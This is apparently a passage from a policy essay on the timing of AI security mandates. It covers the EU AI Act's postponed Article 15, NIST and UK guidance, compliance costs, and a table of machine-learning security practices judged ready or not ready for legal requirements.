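The paper reports a gap of 80% for the ICO toolkit and 69.23% for NIST's framework. These percentages are the share of complaints about each framework that the researchers considered serious, not the share of risks it leaves unresolved, as the paper describes them. Because the calculation includes only complaints, a framework with two complaints, both serious, would have a gap of 100%.

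The figures are also hard to reconcile with the study's own table of concerns:

| Framework | All concerns | High or extremely high | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% |
| ALTAI | 78 | 49 | 63% |
| NIST framework | 28 | 17 | 61% |

On these counts, the three frameworks are practically equal. The study defines high risk both by a matrix and by numerical cut-offs, which may explain the difference. Its chapter on ALTAI reports 28 concerns instead of 78, with the same severity breakdown as the table's row for NIST, so the two frameworks' figures may have been swapped somewhere.

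Another of its measures divides each framework's total risk score among the causes. Because the shares add up to 1, they always average 0.33 across three causes and 0.25 across four, whatever the framework contains. The study nevertheless reports these averages, 0.33 for ALTAI and 0.25 for the others, as evidence of what is wrong with the frameworks.

The researchers agreed closely on whether a concern existed, with reliability scores from 0.84 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Those scores don't cover the ratings of probability and severity, on which the percentages depend. Four industry experts reviewed a selection of the concerns, and at least three had to agree before the researchers kept one. The researchers acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that they may have missed some problems. They also note that ALTAI and the ICO toolkit weren't designed as security standards.

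The individual complaints are therefore more useful than the scores. For example, the researchers had marked the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer as unenforceable, but after talking to the experts they accepted that a company could document each consultation. Similarly, an auditor can check whether a company "considered" prompt injection only if there is a dated record of who considered it, what they decided and why.

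### What it costs, and who can check it

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act. In its proposal, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A study led by the think tank CEPS for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

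These estimates predate the standards and the spread of tools built on language models. The adaptive prompt injection test in the evidence file takes two people three weeks, or 30 working days in total. At an assumed €500 a day, the test costs €15,000, more than the Commission's whole estimate for requirements and verification. The management system is likely to be hardest for small companies to afford, because a firm with one product has only that product's sales to pay for it.

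The European Union's Digital Omnibus simplified the documentation duties for small and medium-sized companies and for somewhat larger ones. The quality management draft also lets providers take their size into account, provided they keep the rigour the law requires. The screening company can therefore write shorter documents, but it still has to test its model with attacks. It can save money by starting the file during development, when the engineers still remember why they chose each control.

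Evidence on the supply of assessors is mostly indirect. Buscemi and colleagues describe member states as unevenly prepared and say notified bodies are being designated gradually. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites an analysis by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which found that the Act is the only one among comparable EU product laws to build in fundamental rights, and that this creates new problems for assessment bodies. For example, an inspector used to measuring lift brakes has no comparable way to measure whether a poisoned hiring tool discriminates.

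Training assessors early is also risky for the firms that employ them. The Pentagon, for example, suspended the phase of CMMC that would have required its cybersecurity assessors' work. A shortage of notified bodies would delay biometric systems and some medical devices, but not the screening tool, which can go on sale after a self-assessment. The national authorities that check such tools later will need people with the same skills as the assessors.

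## Deciding what to mandate, and when

Lawmakers, standards committees and government buyers have to write rules for businesses like the screening company while researchers are still breaking one another's defences. If they act too early, they may force thousands of companies to pay for protection that doesn't work, but while they wait, honest applicants keep losing interviews to people who cheat, and companies build products that are expensive to fix later.

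### The case for mandating early

An employer choosing between two hiring tools can compare prices and try a few CVs, but can't see whether either vendor checks its training data. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for second-hand cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson applied the argument to computer security in 2001. A vendor that spends €15,000 on attack tests has to recover the money from customers who can't see what they are paying for, and a rival can charge less by skipping the tests unless the law sets a minimum that both must meet.

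Better-informed employers wouldn't solve the whole problem, because much of the harm falls on other people. When a weak candidate cheats the tool, the employer wastes an hour on an interview. The applicant who should have had that interview loses more, isn't the vendor's customer and will probably never find out. Similarly, in 2016 malicious software called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. Its operators used the devices to knock large websites offline. The cameras still worked, so their owners had little reason to complain and the manufacturers had little reason to change the passwords.

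In principle, victims of poor security could sue. But American courts almost never rule clearly on who is liable, partly because victims have trouble showing that they are entitled to sue, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report on a July 2022 workshop of experts from industry, universities and government. Without such rulings, no clear standard has developed for ordinary software, let alone for machine learning.

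Early decisions can also be hard to reverse. Most machine learning libraries, for example, resize images by default in a way that leaves models open to evasion. Safer methods exist, but a trained model can't easily switch to one without substantial retraining. One workshop participant remarked that adding a model to a product takes two lines of code, while adding defences can take hundreds. The screening company could make a similar mistake by storing recruiters' decisions without recording who made each one. In the company's first year, a rule requiring those names would add only one database column. Without it, by the third year nobody could reconstruct the missing names, and the company couldn't remove a corrupt recruiter's labels without discarding everyone else's.

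In Europe, consumer groups and data protection authorities have most clearly defended imposing duties early. vzbv (2025), the German federation of consumer organisations, told the Commission that it should neither delay the AI Act nor weaken the rules for smaller companies. EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection bodies, argued that delays should be short because AI is evolving rapidly. Industry groups usually cite the same rapid change as a reason for longer delays. In Britain, 80% of respondents to the government's 2024 consultation on AI security supported its plan, but the proposed code was voluntary.

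### The case for waiting

A rule can only require defences that exist, and Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve published defences they tested. If a legislature had required one of the broken defences by name, companies would now be paying for something a skilled attacker can bypass. In June, NIST presented Vassilev's proof about guardrails as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. The AI Act took more than three years to negotiate, and a law that takes that long is poorly suited to listing techniques that need updating every few months.

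Fixed rules also direct money towards whatever an inspector checks, and a policy document is much easier to check than a model. Musser and colleagues raise the worse possibility that organisations will avoid looking for weaknesses because they would rather not know about them. Suppose a law banned the sale of hiring tools with known vulnerabilities. The screening company, whose testers found a working attack on day 12, would have to stop selling its tool, while a competitor that had never run a test could carry on.

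Setting up a quality management system might also cost a company without one about €200,000, according to estimates made for the Commission. That is 20% of annual revenue for a firm with sales of €1 million, and 0.02% for one with sales of €1 billion. EAIF (2025), which represents European AI start-ups and smaller companies, told the Commission that the Act's timeline was too ambitious and that the standards were unlikely to be ready. Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel argues that the slow process of writing guidelines favours established companies, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service.

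Large companies wanted a delay too. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, called it necessary. This counts slightly against the argument that compliance protects big firms from small competitors, since firms with that advantage would have less reason to want a delay. Perhaps the advantage is real but smaller than the cost of making dozens of products comply.

The experts at the 2022 workshop generally avoided proposing sweeping legislation, because most known attacks had taken place in laboratories and nobody knew much about the weaknesses in deployed systems. But they expected attacks to increase and wanted to immediately start building ways to handle them. The workshop took place four months before the release of ChatGPT. Prompt injection has since caused incidents in working products, so the fact that most attacks known in 2022 came from laboratories is a weaker reason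 for caution than it was.

### Why the EU's dates moved

The EU acted early: it wrote the security requirement into law in 2024 and gave providers of hiring tools until August 2026 to meet it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the requirement now starts in December 2027.

According to the European Union's amending regulation, the date was changed because standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise companies, and keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs too much. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives much the same reason. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

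The standards were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed their status on July 10, about three weeks before the original deadline. The quality management standard had passed its final vote but was not yet published. The cybersecurity and risk management drafts were still out for public comment, and the drafts on bias and data quality had not got that far. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, considers the member states' delays an even bigger factor. In August 2026 the screening company would have had to decide what "appropriate" meant without a cited security standard and, in some countries, without an authority to ask.

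Critics replied that the companies calling for a pause were mainly responsible for holding up the standards. *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, attributes this view to civil society and standards organisations. Its source is an open letter that BEUC itself signed, so this is one side's accusation. Still, companies' employees sit on the committees that write standards, and if a law takes effect only when the standard is finished, a company that dislikes the law has a reason to let the work drag on.

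The Commission's first proposal had this weakness because the requirements would have started six months after it confirmed that standards or other tools were available, or by December 2027 at the latest for hiring tools. Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates. CCIA Europe had asked for those exact dates, and BEUC had wanted any extension to be unconditional and non-renewable. Although the two groups disagreed about almost everything else, neither wanted a deadline that depended on the Commission's confirmation.

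The Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million in administrative costs. It did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. The estimate doesn't include the harm that 16 more months of unregulated hiring tools would do to applicants, so the official figures can't show whether the delay was worthwhile.

The handling of the delay also did damage. Caroli pointed out that the Commission could have moved only the date in a couple of months, but tied it to a much larger package. If negotiations had overrun, the old requirements would have applied briefly, until the amendment postponed them. The amendment took effect six days before that could happen. A company that had prepared for August 2026 had by then spent money that its competitors could keep for another year. It may be slower to believe the next deadline,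 even though the law firm CMS's *The EU's Digital Omnibus* (2026) sensibly advises clients not to treat the change as a general pause.

On balance, the supporters of waiting were right that a vague duty without standards would have been expensive to interpret, but they were less convincing about the need to delay all of Article 15. The postponement included basic measures that needed no new standard, such as separate accounts for the training pipeline. The EDPB and EDPS had suggested keeping the original timeline for some obligations, such as transparency, and lawmakers could have divided the security requirements in the same way.

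### Voluntary guidance was late too

NIST's work on its voluntary control overlays has also been slow, which suggests that legal deadlines are not the main obstacle. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and the outline for predictive AI in January 2026, and asked for comments by February 13 to consider for the first public draft. In early December its project page still listed no public draft of any of the five planned overlays. The only news since January was the name change from "AI" to "SI".

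Rule-makers who wait for finished guidance may wait a long time, because the work is difficult and the same few experts are in demand everywhere. CEN and CENELEC missed their legal deadline by more than a year. NIST was also slow to produce its overlays, which no law depended on.

The revisions to NIST's taxonomy of attacks give a rough idea of how quickly the subject changes. Tabassi and colleagues produced the first draft in October 2019. A new draft replaced it in March 2023 and was finalized in January 2024. The next edition followed about 14 months later, and the draft of November 2026 about 20 months after that. In the time the EU took to pass the AI Act, at least two editions would have been published and replaced.

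The taxonomy has changed less than the number of editions suggests, though. The 2019 draft already covered poisoning, evasion and the extraction of data and models, all of which are still included. Newer editions mostly added to the taxonomy, first with attacks on generative models and then, in the current draft, with a separate index of attacks on agents.

Article 15(5) has aged in much the same way. Every attack it names is still worth defending against, and its general duty covers prompt injection, which it doesn't name. A law can safely name well-established attacks if it also has a general duty that covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

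### Designs that leave room for change

Rule-makers have tried several ways to act early without fixing the details. All of them can fail.

The EU's main method is to put a **general duty in the law and the details in standards**, which experts can revise without reopening the law. When the standards are late, companies have a duty they can't interpret, and lawmakers come under pressure to suspend it. But the EU doesn't always wait for standards. The amendment that postponed Article 15 also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, and gave providers until December 2, 2026 to comply. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce such images must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the recitals, these should match the state of the art, demonstrably reduce the risk and allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them. No harmonised standard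 specifies how to meet these requirements. Lawmakers considered the harm urgent, and accepted that some providers would learn what counts as "adequate" only when an authority found their safeguards inadequate.

CEN-CENELEC state in the introduction to prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard, that techniques are still evolving and are not equally mature for every type of system. The draft therefore lets a provider use an **alternative measure** when a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as the provider justifies it in the technical documentation. The screening company could use this clause to justify searching for backdoors instead of inspecting the base model's training data.

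A less careful provider could use the same clause to avoid any expensive measure. It might claim that adaptive testing is not reasonably attainable for a company of its size and test only against a list of old attacks. Hiring tools need only a self-assessment, so no outsider has to read that justification before the tool goes on sale. It is also unclear how far a provider that relies on alternatives keeps the presumption of conformity. The clause would be safer if authorities regularly checked a sample of justifications and each one expired after a year, since a technique that is unattainable in 2027 may be freely available in 2028.

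Procurement lets a government impose requirements on its own suppliers before it regulates everyone. In December 2020, the US passed a law that barred federal agencies, starting two years later, from buying connected devices that didn't meet NIST's security guidelines. A government can correct a bad contract clause more easily than a bad statute, and its suppliers give it early evidence of what compliance costs. But procurement rules don't protect people affected by products the government doesn't buy, and small suppliers may stop bidding. They also depend on the government persisting with them, and the Pentagon has already suspended its plan for outside security assessments of contractors.

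A **review date** obliges lawmakers to look at a rule again after a set time. This helps only if someone has collected evidence by then, such as incident reports and test results. Otherwise lawmakers will repeat the original debate. The EU changed its high-risk rules before their scheduled reviews took place. Powers to adjust a law can also end up being used only to loosen it. The amended Act lets the Commission limit certain requirements where other product laws protect people equally well, and BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* warns that this could lead to further deregulation.

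**Test beds and audits** are the most concrete of the eleven recommendations in the summary of the 2022 workshop by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which helped to organise the event. Standards for all machine learning are too general to help a developer verify a particular model, so Musser and colleagues want governments to pick a small number of high-risk uses and build audit tools for them. Their example is NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, to which developers can voluntarily submit their systems. A test bed for hiring tools could test every submitted product with hidden instructions and reworded CVs, and the government could use the results to track how vulnerable the market is and whether it is improving.

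To stop vendors from training their models to pass the test, the operator would have to keep some attacks secret and employ people on government salaries to invent new ones. A voluntary test also attracts the vendors who expect to do well, so it would provide little information about the others unless buyers began to insist on test results.

Musser and colleagues' other recommendations are more modest. They want American agencies to explain how their existing powers apply to AI security and to set concrete minimum standards. They also want more public money for security research and open-source defensive tools, and trusted channels for companies to share information about attacks. They advise against new laws to punish attacks on AI, since many such attacks are probably illegal already and a broad ban could also apply to honest researchers. These steps would cost little and would be useful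 whether or not a mandate followed, but none would compel a careless vendor to act.

### A precedent in connected devices

The last design is a **voluntary code that later becomes law**. Britain has done this once already, for consumer devices such as cameras, smart speakers and baby monitors:

- In October 2018 the government published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines.
- In February 2019 ETSI turned them into a technical specification, and in June 2020 into a European Standard, EN 303 645.
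- In December 2022 the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act became law.
- On April 29, 2024 its security requirements took effect, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The first binding rules covered only three of the 13 subjects. Manufacturers may not ship every device with the same easily guessed password. They must publish a contact for people who find a security flaw and say how long the product will receive security updates. The law sets no minimum period for updates, so a manufacturer could promise very little. But buyers can at least compare the promise with others, which directly addresses the problem that they otherwise can't see how secure a product is.

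The best evidence of an effect concerns the second rule. Copper Horse, a British security company, has surveyed makers of connected devices worldwide to find how many offer a public way to report flaws. The share was just under 10% in 2018. By 2023, after five years of voluntary guidance and with a law on the way, it was about a quarter. It rose to a little over a third in 2024, when the law took effect. The voluntary code alone clearly wasn't enough. The law probably helped, but many of the companies surveyed may not sell in Britain, and manufacturers were also preparing for new EU rules. A published contact also doesn't prove that anyone fixes the flaws. There is little good evidence on whether British homes suffer fewer attacks.

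Britain's AI code has followed the same path more quickly, going from a voluntary code to a European Standard in 11 months, compared with 20 months for devices. If the whole process took as long as it did for devices, binding rules would arrive in the summer of 2030. But they may never arrive, and a company that expects the code to stay voluntary has little reason to spend money on following it.

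The comparison with devices has limits. Anyone can check in a minute whether two cameras have the same password, and a unique password works just as well after attackers learn of the rule. Resistance to prompt injection takes longer to check and weakens once attackers know what the rule requires. A camera's security also changes mainly when its maker sends an update, whereas the screening company produces a new model after every round of hiring. Finally, the British law helps buyers, but telling an employer how long a hiring tool will receive updates does little for an applicant, who never chose it.

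The way the government chose its first rules carries over to machine learning. It made only a few of the 13 guidelines binding at first, picking ones that were cheap, easy to check and hard to argue with, and left the rest in the standard.

### Which practices are ready

A rule-maker can make the same kind of choice for machine learning by considering each practice separately. Let *h* be the harm that a practice prevents each year, *c* its yearly cost and *T* the number of years that the rule-maker might wait. Adding the practice later, instead of building it in now, costs an extra *r*. There is also a probability *p* that the practice turns out to be useless, in which case companies spend *s* on replacing it. Requiring it now is better than waiting if

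*T*(*h* − *c*) + *r* > *p* *s*

The EU's delay is 16 months, so *T* is about 1.33 years. The other figures in this example are invented, for one small provider. Separate accounts for the training pipeline might prevent €8,000 of harm a year and cost €3,000 a year, and adding them later would cost an extra €2,000. There is a 5% chance that they prove useless and cost €10,000 to replace. The left side comes to about €8,700 and the right side to €500, so the rule-maker should act. A particular brand of prompt injection filter might prevent €4,000 of harm a year and cost €3,000 a year, with no extra cost for adding it later. If it has a 60% chance of being useless within a few years and would cost €15,000 to replace, the left side is about €1,300 and the right side €9,000, so the rule-maker should wait.

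The hardest number to estimate is *h*, because the people who suffer the harm rarely know about it and don't respond to consultations. Companies know *c* quite well and have a strong incentive to report it. A rule-maker who relies on consultations will therefore tend to wait too long.

When nobody has the figures, regulators can decide more quickly whether to mandate a practice by asking whether an inspector can tell that a company has done it, and whether it still works once attackers know about it. The table applies these questions to the main practices that a provider like the screening company might use.

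| Practice | Require it now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, limited accounts for people, training and scoring | Yes | Uses ordinary security tools; an inspector can try to log in |
| Model files that can't run code, or isolated loading and conversion | Yes | A program can identify the format, and safe formats are free |
| Fixed versions and hashes for data, models and libraries | Yes | Cheap, and reveals later tampering, though not earlier poisoning |
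| Logs that link each score to a model version, and a stored earlier model | Yes | Without them a company can't find the people affected or restore the service |
| A public contact for reporting flaws | Yes | British law already requires one for consumer devices |
| Limits in ordinary code on what an agent can do | Yes, for tools that take actions | Still hold when an attacker deceives the model |
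| Attack tests by people who know the defences | Yes, but without a fixed pass mark | The test conditions stay valid when the attacks change |
| A list of components, including the base model and datasets | In part | A company can list what it chose, but not what its suppliers don't disclose |
| A maximum attack success rate | No | Depends on the attacker as much as on the product |
| Proof that a model has no backdoor | No | No reliable method exists |
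| A named defence against prompt injection | No | Attackers adapt to it, and the law would keep it in use |
| A fixed level of differential privacy | No | The right balance with accuracy depends on the use |

The row on attack tests is the most debatable, because skilled testers are expensive and there may not be enough of them if every provider needs them in the same month. A rule could set the minimum testing time by how many people a product affects, so that a tool that scores 50 applicants a year for one employer gets two days and a tool that scores a million gets several months. It should also require providers to give customers the result so they can compare tools.

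The component list is a different problem because the base model's developer holds the missing information. The duty must also apply to that developer, or the screening company will have to enter "unknown" in the most important field of its form.

A company must still defend against an attack marked "no" in the table, but the law should set the aim and make the company explain how it tried to achieve it, as Article 15(5) does. If researchers find a dependable way to detect backdoors, that row should change, preferably through a standard rather than a statute.

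The EU has already chosen one date for all of these measures, but the Pentagon hasn't, because section 1513 of the defence act sets no deadline and lets it introduce its AI security framework in stages. It could put the first five rows into new contracts next year and add the rest as they mature. The Ohio firm that predicts truck failures would then have a short list of measures to work on now, most of which it should be taking even without a mandate.
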